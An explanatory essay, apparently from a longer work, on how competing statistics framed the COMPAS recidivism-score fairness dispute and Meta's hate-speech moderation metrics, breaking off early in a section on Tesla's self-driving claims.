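ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the Broward County sheriff and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. Its reporters then searched public records up to 1 April 2016 for new arrests. According to Northpointe's guide, the main score predicted a new offence within two years, so the reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and ignored traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk" because Northpointe had written that both drew more interest from supervising agencies.

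ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives results for 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Low score | Higher-risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 |

Both kinds of error favoured white defendants when ProPublica compared people who, judging by arrest records, had gone on to behave in the same way. The *false positive rate*, the share of people with no new arrest whom COMPAS had rated higher risk, was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The *false negative rate*, the share of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS had rated low risk, was 28% for Black defendants (532 of 1,901) and 48% for white defendants (461 of 966).

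Some critics thought it unfair to count medium scores as higher risk. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, which made the ratio between them larger. Differences in criminal record did not fully explain the gap. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reports that, among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, number of earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

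### Northpointe's reply

Three Northpointe researchers, William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, reanalysed ProPublica's data. Based on their work, Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion that the scores were racially biased. The researchers argued that the right test was *predictive parity*, which means that a given risk label is right equally often in each group.

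The number to compare is the *positive predictive value*, the share of people with a higher-risk label who go on to have a new arrest. In the table above, it was 63% for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854). Of the people given the label, it was wrong for 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants, which by this measure put white defendants at a slight disadvantage. ProPublica had published the 63% and 59% figures in its own analysis.

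ProPublica divided the 805 false alarms by the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, while Northpointe divided the same 805 by the 2,174 Black defendants with a higher-risk label. These denominators are easy to mix up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as a share of the people predicted to have the trait, which is Northpointe's denominator.

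Northpointe calculated error rates among defendants who received the same label, which is useful to a judge who sees the label and wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica calculated them among defendants who had the same outcome, which is useful to a defendant who will not reoffend and wants to know the chance of being labelled high risk anyway.

Northpointe's version of predictive parity also covers only the higher-risk label. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated low risk, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants were arrested again. Low scores were therefore less reliable for Black defendants, an error in their favour.

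Other defenders of COMPAS used a related test called *calibration*, which checks, for each score from 1 to 10, whether people with that score reoffend at the same rate in each group. COMPAS roughly passed this test too.

### Why both sets of figures follow from the same data

Chouldechova showed that a single equation connects the two sides' measures. In a group of N defendants, p is the base rate, the share of them with a new arrest. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value.

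1. There are pN people with a new arrest. The score misses a share FNR of them, so it correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR).
2. Of all the people it flags, a share PPV are correct and 1 − PPV are false alarms. Each correct flag therefore comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms, which makes pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms in total.
3. The false positive rate is this total divided by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest. N cancels, leaving:

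FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The base rate in Broward County was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With these numbers, the equation gives ProPublica's false positive rates.

| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.06 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 45% |
| White defendants | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 23% |

The largest difference between the rows is in the first column, which depends only on the base rate. Suppose a higher-risk label had been equally reliable for both groups, with a positive predictive value of 60%, and the score had missed the same share of reoffenders in each, with a false negative rate of 40%. The last two terms would then multiply to 0.4 in each row, and the false positive rates would be 42% and 26%. The gap would still be 16 points, compared with the actual 21. If base rates differ, an imperfect score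 with predictive parity must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates or both.

The equation also helps trace the effects of a mistake in ProPublica's data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that people scored after 1 April 2014 could not have been followed for two years. ProPublica had dropped those with no new arrest but kept 998 who had been arrested again. Without these 998, the share of all defendants who reoffended within two years falls from 45.1% to 36.2%.

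The mistake hardly affected ProPublica's main figures. The false positive rate did not change, because it is calculated only from people with no new arrest, and the false negative rate barely changed. But the mistake made Northpointe's labels look more reliable than they were. If both rates are held at their original values, the equation gives a positive predictive value of about 52% for all defendants, instead of the 61% ProPublica reported. The base rates of 51% and 39% are probably too high as well.

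### A wider impossibility result

Chouldechova's equation applies once someone has chosen a cut-off between low and higher risk. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They considered three conditions on a score that states a probability:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 30%, 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
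- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates. In a calibrated score, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. If x is the average score of people who reoffend and y is the average score of those who do not, then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups but p is not, the equation can hold for both only when x is 1 and y is 0. Everyone who reoffends then has a score of 100% and everyone else has 0%, which is perfect prediction.

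If base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three conditions, but such a score would be useless to a judge. Even approximately meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result also applies to a human judge's estimates, so courts could not avoid it by abandoning software. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends this line of work from particular combinations of criteria to any finite checklist of them.

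Kleinberg and his co-authors wrote that they did not intend to recommend how anyone should resolve the conflict.

### Was Northpointe deflecting the criticism?

Northpointe and ProPublica each used a recognised measure that supported its case. Northpointe had a commercial reason to reject the charge, but the measure it used, predictive parity, is closely related to calibration, which specialists in educational and psychological testing already accepted as a standard of fairness. Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army had used an approach like ProPublica's in a 2006 study of a different risk score.

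By Northpointe's own standard, predictive parity, the score was unfair to women. ProPublica found that among people with high scores, about 61% of men but only 48% of women reoffended within two years. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use. This is some evidence that the company took the standard seriously when the result was inconvenient, though it may have had other reasons for making that version.

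Northpointe's conclusion was too strong, however. The figures showed that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants, which is evidence against one kind of racial bias, but the company presented it as a rejection of the whole charge. It also stressed that predictive models require "a solid understanding of the techniques and methodological nuances". Insurers had defended actuarial fairness in a similar tone. Yet ProPublica had calculated its error rates correctly from its data, and a reader did not need advanced statistics to ask why 45% of Black defendants with no new arrest had received a higher-risk label.

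The impossibility results help Northpointe answer the complaint that it should have satisfied everyone, but they help less in defending this particular score, because the size of the conflict depends on how accurate the score is. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) quantify this for scores that are calibrated over the whole population. They add up the gaps between two groups in calibration and in average scores, weighted by how many people each gap affects, and call the total the "unfairness budget". It equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a number that depends only on how the groups differ in their outcomes. Reducing the mean squared error by a tenth therefore reduces the total by a tenth.

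COMPAS had plenty of room for improvement, since its ratings matched the outcome for only 65% of the defendants in ProPublica's table. But Elzayn and Goldin's total is a net figure, in which a gap that hurts one group can cancel out a gap that hurts the other, so a smaller total does not guarantee that each gap has shrunk. When they ran standard software for reducing unfairness on the COMPAS data, it tended to reduce one kind of unfairness but increase both another kind and the total.

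Even if the score stays the same, someone has to decide which measure to give up. Chouldechova calculated what would happen if Black defendants had the same positive predictive value as white defendants, 59%, and the same false positive rate. The score would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend, compared with 28% in ProPublica's data. She thought it might sometimes be better to give up predictive parity, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group.

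*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of separate cut-offs for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. Lowering the cut-off for the group with the lower base rate raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, the same as the other group's, but reduces its positive predictive value from 68.5% to 53.9% and overall accuracy from 75.1% to 72.9%. More harmless people in that group get a higher-risk label, and nobody in the other group gets a better score. A court could instead raise the cut-off for the group with the higher base rate, which would spare some of its harmless members but miss more people who reoffend. Separate cut-offs would also mean treating two defendants with the same score differently because of their race.

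### What each mistake costs

Philosophers have since argued about whether either measure captures fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) supports Northpointe's general approach. He examines eleven statistical criteria and argues that only calibration could be necessary for a fair prediction. He imagines two rooms of people flipping coins. In room A, half the people have coins that land heads 90% of the time, and the other half have coins that do so 10% of the time. In room B, the chances are 60% and 40%. An algorithm knows each coin's chance of landing heads and predicts heads whenever that chance is above 50%.

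On average, half the flips in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal, but the algorithm wrongly predicts heads for 10% of the tails in room A and 40% of those in room B. Nobody could make better predictions with the same information, and the algorithm ignores which room a person is in. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates do not in themselves make a prediction unfair. The example also counts against predictive parity, the measure Northpointe relied on, because a prediction of heads is right 90% of the time in room A and 60% in room B. Hedden's argument does support the calibration test that other defenders used.

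Some of Hedden's opponents think a history of unequal policing or poverty matters to fairness, and coins have no such history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an objection by Lily Hu, who points out that everyone belongs to many groups at once. A score may be calibrated for Black and white defendants but not for young Black women, for example, and only a perfect score is calibrated for every possible group. Hu therefore rejects the claim that a calibrated score means the same thing regardless of a person's group.

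The philosophers Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King think fairness requires equal care for each group, and they treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unfairness. In Broward County, COMPAS made about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants, and about three false positives for every four false negatives among white defendants. Deborah Hellman, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, regards such a difference as only a warning sign, because base rates also affect the ratio.

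How much a mistake matters depends on what the court does with the score. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives everyone with a higher-risk label the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. If those sentences differed by ten months, then under the Broward error rates Black defendants would get about two months more on average than white defendants, both among those with no new arrest and among those with one. If a higher-risk label instead led to a place on a job training scheme, the same error rates would mean more help for Black defendants.

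Officials who use such scores must decide how many harmless people they are willing to detain to prevent one new crime. Chouldechova cites estimates that a miss is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. Each estimate includes a judgment about what a person's freedom is worth, and that judgment cannot be derived from the impossibility results.

The policy can also affect the base rates. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people whose decision to break a rule depends partly on how the authorities will classify them. An institution could first equalise the error rates, then adjust the penalties or rewards until both groups comply equally often, which would equalise the base rates and remove the conflict between the two measures. But the same label might then bring a heavier fine in one group than in the other. Penn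 and Patty compare this to fines that rise with income, which many people accept, but a sentence that depended on race would be much harder to defend.

Judges can override recommendations based on risk scores. A 2019 study by Alex Albright, also described in the encyclopedia, found that they imposed cash bail against the recommendation more often for Black defendants. A score could therefore pass every statistical test and still be followed by unequal decisions. Narayanan (2025) argues more generally in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms are only loosely connected to what happens to people, and that critics should examine the organisations that use the algorithms.

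### New arrests and new crimes

Both sides measured reoffending by new arrests, but most crimes do not lead to an arrest. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Many people ProPublica counted as false positives may have committed crimes without getting caught. Police can also arrest innocent people.

If the police catch offenders from one group more often, recorded base rates can differ even when behaviour does not. Suppose 60% of defendants in each group commit another crime, and the police arrest 85% of the Black offenders and 65% of the white ones. The recorded base rates would be 51% and 39%, the same as those in Broward County. Arrest records alone are therefore not enough to establish whether policing caused the gap there. In this example, a score that predicted arrests equally well for both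 groups would underestimate reoffending by white defendants more than by Black defendants. Northpointe's test would not reveal the problem, because it also uses arrests.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test of construct validity that does not require choosing between fairness measures. The test checks whether an algorithm predicts a reasonable stand-in for its target better than it predicts something it should not be measuring, such as race. For a risk score, one could test whether it predicts new arrests better than it predicts whether the defendant is under 25, since age was the strongest predictor of a higher-risk score in ProPublica's analysis. Passing would not prove that arrests are a good measure of crime, because the method takes the stand-in as given. If an algorithm cannot pass, Coston recommends that its developers reconsider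 what they are trying to predict and whether they should predict it at all.

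## Content moderation at Facebook: from removals to views to mistakes

Since May 2018 Facebook has published figures on how it enforces its rules on hate speech, nudity, violence and other banned content. The company renamed itself Meta in October 2021 and also owns Instagram. It has twice changed which figure it stresses most. For hate speech, it first stressed the share of removed posts that it found before users complained. In November 2020 it turned to how often users see hate speech, and since January 2025 it has stressed how many posts it removes by mistake. It was being criticised both times, but it had a good argument for each change.

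### The proactive rate

The *proactive rate* is the share of the content a platform acted on that the platform found before a user reported it. Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% in the last quarter of 2017 to about 95% three years later, according to *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, a post by Kantor, one of the company's product managers.

The rise reflected a real change in how Facebook worked. In 2016 the company relied mainly on user reports, so someone had to see a hateful post, recognise that it broke the rules and report it. Kantor points out that people in areas with low digital literacy may not know they can report a post, while other users report television spoilers or posts about a rival sports team. Software can find some hateful posts before their targets see them.

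Meta explains in *Proactive rate* (2023) that it uses the metric as an indicator of "how effectively we detect violations". It acknowledges that the rate leaves out violations the company never detected and how many people saw a post before the company found it. The rate can also change when the software stays the same. If spammers share one malicious link in 10 million posts and Facebook blocks them all, the rate rises during the attack and falls afterwards.

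### How 97% and 4% can both be true

Frances Haugen, a data scientist, left Facebook in May 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of internal documents. The *Wall Street Journal* published stories based on them, and Haugen's lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*.

Several of the documents estimate how much hate speech Facebook acted on. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carries the opening of a *Journal* article, describes two. In mid-2019 a senior engineer calculated that the company's automated systems removed posts that accounted for only 2% of the views of hate speech. In March 2021 another team put the share at 3% to 5%. A third document, quoted in Haugen's complaints, counts posts instead of views. It puts deletions at "less than 5% of all of the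 hate speech posted to Facebook" and describes even that estimate as optimistic.

By October 2021, Facebook was reporting a proactive rate of more than 97%. This rate and the leaked estimates have different denominators, as do the invented forum's 98% and 5%. Suppose users write 1,000 posts that break the hate speech rules.

| What happens to the post | Number of posts |
|---|---|
| Facebook's software finds it first, and Facebook removes it | 39 |
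| A user reports it first, and Facebook removes it | 1 |
| It stays up | 960 |

The proactive rate is 97.5% (39 of 40), but Facebook has removed only 4% of the 1,000 hateful messages. If users had posted 10,000 and Facebook had removed the same 40, the proactive rate would still be 97.5%.

The rate can even rise because Facebook removes less. If human reviewers had also removed ten more posts after complaints from users, the software's 39 removals would have been 78% of a total of 50. If Facebook drops those ten complaints, the rate rises to 97.5% and ten more hateful posts stay on the site. According to the *Journal*, something like this happened around 2019, when Facebook cut the time its reviewers spent on complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. Fox Business says this "inflated the apparent success" of the technology in the public figures.

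This cannot explain most of the improvement since 2017, because the software also found far more hate speech. Facebook acted on 9.5 million pieces of hate speech in the first quarter of 2020 and 22.1 million in the third. It found about 95% of the third-quarter total before users did.

The leak also revealed staff estimates of the share of hate speech that Facebook acted on, which outsiders could not work out from the published figures. Facebook had chosen not to publish these estimates. They were rough, which is a reason for caution, but the company could have given a range, as it already did for other metrics.

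### Prevalence

*Prevalence* is the estimated share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. Facebook estimates it by sampling views and having people label the content. At least two reviewers check each item, and a third decides if they disagree. The first estimate for hate speech, published on 19 November 2020, was 0.10% to 0.11% of views.

Guy Rosen, the vice-president responsible for enforcing the rules, defended prevalence as a measure in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, published in October 2021 while newspapers were reporting on the leak. He argued that removal is only one way to fight hate speech. Facebook deletes a post automatically only when its software is very confident, because mistakes can silence people who are describing or condemning abuse. When the software is less sure, Facebook can show the post to fewer people or stop recommending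 the group it came from. Prevalence reflects all of these actions, while the proactive rate, Rosen wrote, "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

In the example above, the 960 posts left up might receive 100,000 of the site's 100 million views, a prevalence of 0.10%. If Facebook moved them down users' feeds and halved their views, prevalence would fall to 0.05% with all 960 posts still on the site. Facebook could then truthfully report a proactive rate of 97.5%, a removal rate of 4% and a prevalence of 0.05%.

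Rosen was right that prevalence is the better of the two published measures. Its sample includes posts that neither the software nor any user noticed, so Facebook cannot improve the figure by ignoring complaints. Prevalence also accounts for each post's audience. By the time Rosen wrote, it had fallen to about 0.05%, even though the company had recently widened its rules to ban Holocaust denial and some depictions of blackface. The wider rules should have raised the figure, so the fall is more impressive than it looks.

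Facebook had also adopted prevalence as a measure well before the leak. Abril (2020), in *Facebook's latest efforts to combat hate speech aren't enough, ADL says*, reports that the company was already calling it its "North Star" in November 2020. Facebook was under pressure then too, a few months after civil rights groups organised an advertising boycott. But neither Twitter nor YouTube published a comparable figure, according to NDTV Gadgets 360, and Facebook could have answered the boycott with the proactive rate alone.

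Prevalence does not measure how much hate speech Facebook removes, which is what the leaked estimates covered. The difference matters for deterrence because Facebook did not punish accounts whose posts it only showed to fewer people.

### Who sees the hate speech

Prevalence is an average over all users. If 100 people each view 10,000 items and prevalence is 0.05%, hate speech accounts for 500 of their million views. Each person might see five hateful posts, or five people might see 100 each and the other 95 none.

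The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, raised this problem the day after Facebook published its first estimate. The ADL's *Facebook's Transparency Reporting Continues to Obscure the Scope and Impact* (2020) argues that Facebook's algorithms choose posts to suit each user, so people who already seek out hateful material probably see much more of it than average. The ADL also asked for separate figures on hate speech against Jews, Muslims, Black people and other groups.

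Meta still had no such figures in July 2026, when Benjamin Good, its global director of core policy, gave evidence to an Australian royal commission on antisemitism. Good said the company does not track hateful conduct by targeted group, according to *Platforms can't measure antisemitism* in The Australian Jewish News. Meta therefore could not use its own data to tell the commission whether antisemitism on its platforms was rising or falling.

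A global average can also hide a crisis in a small country. If prevalence is 0.05% everywhere except in a country with 0.5% of Facebook's views, where it is ten times as high, the global figure is still only about 0.052%. The leaked documents suggest that such differences were likely. One described the rate of action against hate speech in Afghanistan as "worryingly low", and another said that much anti-Muslim content in India went undetected because Facebook had no software to detect it in Hindi or Bengali. Sampling can find posts that such software misses, but Meta said in 2022 that its prevalence estimates did not cover every language.

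### Billions of views

The ADL also used prevalence to estimate the total number of hate speech views. It assumed that a daily user views 5,000 pieces of content a week, about five of them hateful, and multiplied those five views by Facebook's 1.82 billion daily users. This gave up to 10 billion views of hate speech a week, or 520 billion a year. Facebook told Abril that prevalence gave a broad picture and that people should not use it to make assumptions about the average user's experience.

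The conversion is legitimate, because a small share of a very large total can still be a lot of abuse. But the ADL had guessed the figure of 5,000, and Facebook had not answered its request to confirm it. A later estimate suggests the guess may have been far too high. *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?*, by the Online Hate Prevention Institute (OHPI), an Australian charity, reports OHPI's calculation for the royal commission that every 100,000 Australian Facebook users see 577,430 pieces of hateful material a year. That is about six per person, compared with more than 250 in the ADL's estimate.

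Prevalence had fallen in the meantime. Michael West Media's *How online hate speech slips through the cracks at Meta* quotes Good as saying that hateful conduct makes up roughly 0.02% of content. If OHPI used a similar figure, the fall in prevalence explains about a fivefold difference between the two estimates, and the remaining tenfold difference comes from how much content each organisation thinks a person views. Meta could settle the latter by publishing average views per user alongside prevalence.

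Meta and its critics each have a reason to prefer their own unit, hundredths of a percent for Meta and billions for the critics. OHPI's unit, hateful views per 100,000 people per year, is more useful than either because readers can compare it between countries and over time.

### What the auditors checked

In August 2020 Facebook promised an outside audit of its metrics. It hired the accounting firm EY, which examined the figures for the last quarter of 2021. Sarang announced the outcome for Meta in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, writing that "no company should grade its own homework".

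In an opinion included in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), EY found that Meta had calculated the metrics according to its stated criteria and that the results were "fairly stated, in all material respects". This is useful evidence that Meta did not make up its numbers or get the arithmetic wrong.

But EY gave no opinion on Meta's rules or on how Meta identified and labelled the content that broke them. Prevalence depends on those labels, so if reviewers wrongly pass half of the hateful posts in a sample, the estimate will be about half what it should be. An auditor who checks only the calculation will not notice the error. The audit therefore did little to test whether the metric measures what it is meant to measure. A stronger audit would give the same sample to independent reviewers and compare their labels with Meta's.

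The royal commission heard that users had reported four antisemitic posts to Meta in connection with the inquiry. Meta first found that the posts broke no rules, and removed them only after a second review. Reviewers check prevalence samples more carefully than ordinary complaints, but they follow Meta's rules and training in both cases, so similar mistakes could affect the prevalence figures.

### Counting mistakes

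Before Donald Trump returned to office, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, admitted in a post that "our error rates are too high" and that the company often took down harmless content (quoted in The National News Desk's *Meta says it's moderating too harshly*). In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would search proactively mainly for illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, and rely more on user reports for the rest. It would also require more confidence before removing a post and lift some restrictions on what users could say about subjects such as immigration and gender.

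Zuckerberg acknowledged that "we're going to catch less bad stuff" but said Meta would also take down fewer innocent people's posts, in remarks quoted in Information Age's *Meta, TikTok grilled at antisemitism royal commission*.

Meta's reports then began to lead with mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, excluding action against large spam attacks. It also reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by half since the last quarter of 2024. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced a worldwide measure, "enforcement precision", which is the share of removals that were correct. Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The latest figures, in Meta's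 *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), are about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026.

The 75% reduction in mistakes doesn't account for how many posts Meta removed, so it may not mean that Meta's decisions became more accurate. A company that removes 1,000 posts and gets 15% of them wrong makes 150 mistakes. If it removes only 250 posts and still gets 15% wrong, it makes about 38, a reduction of 75% with no gain in accuracy. SMEX, a digital rights group, made this criticism after the first report, arguing that mistakes had fallen partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations.

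The worldwide figures suggest only a modest gain in accuracy. Meta's estimate for December 2024 implies a precision of 80% to 90%, and the first published figures were around 90%. The comparison is rough because the December estimate was a range and excluded spam attacks, but it does not suggest an improvement as large as the 75%.

Precision is the same calculation as the positive predictive value that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. Like the proactive rate, it is a share of the content that Meta acted on. Facebook could remove one obvious slur, leave everything else up and report a precision of 100%. Taken alone, the new headline measure therefore has the same main weakness as the first, because it ignores violating content that Facebook leaves up. Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted. Since it removes less than 1% of content, that figure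 would be below 1% even if every removal were wrong.

The case for publishing precision is still strong. A wrongful removal silences somebody, and neither earlier measure counted such mistakes. A platform judged only on prevalence has an incentive to delete anything doubtful. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights organisation, had long criticised Meta's removals. It welcomed the company's admission that automated flagging caused mistakes, but doubted whether Meta would apply its new tolerance evenly. Good told the royal commission that Jewish users had lost posts in which they spoke out against antisemitism.

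Meta promised in May 2022 to report on the accuracy of its decisions, so it did not invent the measure to suit the politics of 2025. Until it published that figure, outsiders had to rely on the number of posts it restored, which badly understates its mistakes because many people never appeal. In the last quarter of 2021, Facebook acted on 17.4 million pieces of hate speech and restored 293,000, or 1.7%. Meta took more than three years to keep its promise, and published the accuracy figure only after adopting a policy that would make the figure look better.

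### Fewer removals, the same prevalence

The royal commission compared removals before and after the change. Facebook acted on 5.8 million pieces of hateful conduct (Meta's current term for hate speech) between October and December 2024 and 1.2 million between July and September 2025, a fall of 79%. On Instagram, the number fell from 7.4 million to 2 million. When the commissioner asked for a plausible explanation, Good replied, "I truly don't know, and I don't want to speculate", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

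Good also told the commission that prevalence had stayed low. OHPI argues that this should be impossible after such a large fall in removals, unless either Facebook had been removing huge amounts of material that nobody would have seen or prevalence does not reflect what users see.

The leaked estimates from 2021 suggest another explanation. If removals used to prevent only 4% of the views that hate speech would otherwise have received, the other 96% still occurred. Cutting removals by 79% would raise that share to about 99%. Prevalence would then rise from 0.020% to about 0.021%, too small a change to show up in figures that Meta rounds to the nearest hundredth of a percent. This is only a possibility, because Facebook's detection may have improved since 2021. If it is correct, Meta's claim about prevalence is true, but the removals the company once advertised had done little to reduce how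 much hate speech people saw.

The change in the rules is another possible explanation. Suppose ten of every 10,000 views are of posts that insult immigrants, all of which break the old rules. If new rules permit four of the ten, prevalence falls from 0.10% to 0.06%, even though users see the same posts. Removals also fall, because Meta has less to remove. The rules affect precision too, because removing a newly permitted post used to be correct and is now a mistake.

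Meta does not recalculate old figures when its rules change. EY's report notes that the effects appear in the period of the update. A simple remedy would be for reviewers to label the same sample under both the old and new rules for one quarter after each change. If Meta published both results, readers could tell how much of any change in the figures came from the new rules.

Prevalence has clearly risen in one category, violent and graphic content on Facebook.

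| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

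Meta's reports usually compare each period with the previous one and say that prevalence was consistent in most areas. Over these six quarters, however, the figure for violent content tripled. To its credit, Meta attributed part of the rise in early 2025, and a further rise in the second quarter, to its own effort to reduce mistakes. But if new reviewer training can also cause much of an increase, changes of this size in other categories may have little to do with what users see. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds another complication, because the company said in March that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence in its next reports.

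Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined almost 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of the US Congress and found that abuse had tripled since the change. Angrier politics could account for some of the increase, and the group is a committed critic of the platforms. Its finding is compatible with Meta's because comments to a few hundred politicians are a tiny part of what people view on Facebook.

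The ADL tested Instagram in 2026 by reporting posts that its researchers judged hateful or extremist, and found that Instagram left 93% of them up. The test measures what happens after a user complains, which Meta's figures omit and which matters more now that the company relies on complaints. But the ADL chose the posts by its own definition, so the 93% combines failures to enforce Meta's rules with disagreement over what those rules should be.

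Companies also still report the proactive rate. In March 2026 Meta said it had removed 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. TikTok told the royal commission that 98% of the content it removed in Australia in early 2026 had come down before a user reported it. Neither figure measures how many scams or abusive videos stayed up.

### The most popular posts

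Facebook also changed how people measured popularity on its site. CrowdTangle, a tool Facebook bought in 2016, let journalists and researchers see how many likes, comments and shares public posts received. In 2020 Kevin Roose, a reporter at the *New York Times*, began using it to publish daily lists of the links with the most engagement on American Facebook pages. Right-wing commentators such as Ben Shapiro and Dan Bongino often dominated the lists.

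Facebook objected that engagement does not measure how many people see a post. In August 2021 it published its first Widely Viewed Content Report, which ranked American posts, links and websites by audience. Many of the top posts were memes and harmless questions, and partisan commentators were far less prominent.

Reach is a better measure than engagement of what most people see. If 50 million people see one post and 100,000 react to it, while 5 million see another and 500,000 react, the first has the larger audience but the second ranks higher by engagement. Engagement rankings such as Roose's lists still gave some indication of what the system rewarded. Facebook had redesigned its feed in 2018 to favour posts that prompted interaction, and an internal report in Haugen's complaints found that links attracting more negative comments were likely to get more traffic.

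A ranking by reach also covers very little of what people view. In the third quarter of 2025, the 20 most viewed websites accounted for about 0.4% of all views in Facebook's feed. Whether those sites carry recipes or conspiracy theories, they are weak evidence about the other 99.6%.

Two days after the first report appeared, the *New York Times* revealed that Facebook had prepared an earlier edition, for the first quarter of 2021, and shelved it because executives worried about how it would look. The most viewed link in that edition was a newspaper article about a Florida doctor who died after receiving a coronavirus vaccine. Facebook then released the earlier edition, saying it had held it back to make fixes. This is better evidence about motive than the timing of a change usually provides, because Facebook had both results and published the more flattering one first.

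The new measure soon embarrassed Facebook in a different way. According to Geek News Central's *Meta Releases Community Standards Enforcement* (2022), the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2022 that Meta had set up a "war room" because stolen memes, spam and posts designed to provoke replies kept dominating the lists. To its credit, Meta kept publishing the reports.

In August 2024, less than three months before the American presidential election, Meta closed CrowdTangle. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes view counts, which CrowdTangle had lacked, but Meta limited access mainly to approved researchers at universities and non-profit organisations, so most news organisations could no longer compile lists like Roose's. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* says the company has continued to expand researchers' access. Facebook's preference for measuring reach was reasonable,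 but the company could have kept open the tool that let reporters calculate other measures.

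## Driver assistance and driverless cars: what counts as self-driving and as safer

Companies that automate driving have had to defend the claims that their cars drive themselves and are safer than human drivers. Tesla, the American electric carmaker, has changed what it means by "self-driving" several times since 2016. Both Tesla and Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, support their safety claims by publishing crash statistics that favour them. Outsiders have been able to check Waymo's statistics much more thoroughly than Tesla's.

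### Four versions of "Full Self-Driving"

On 19 October 2016 Tesla announced that every car it was now building had the hardware for full self-driving. It promised that full autonomy would make a Tesla "substantially safer than a human driver" (reprinted by The Auto Channel as *All Tesla Cars Being Produced Now Have Full Self-Driving Hardware*, 2016). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told reporters that the hardware was capable of "Level 5 autonomy", according to The Drive. Burgess (2016) reported in *All Tesla cars in production to now have full self-driving hardware* that the software was due in 2017.

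SAE International, an engineering association, defines the levels of driving automation. At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person has to watch the road constantly and be ready to take over at once. At Level 4 the car does all the driving within set limits, such as one city or good weather. Level 5 has no such limits, so the car can drive wherever a person could.

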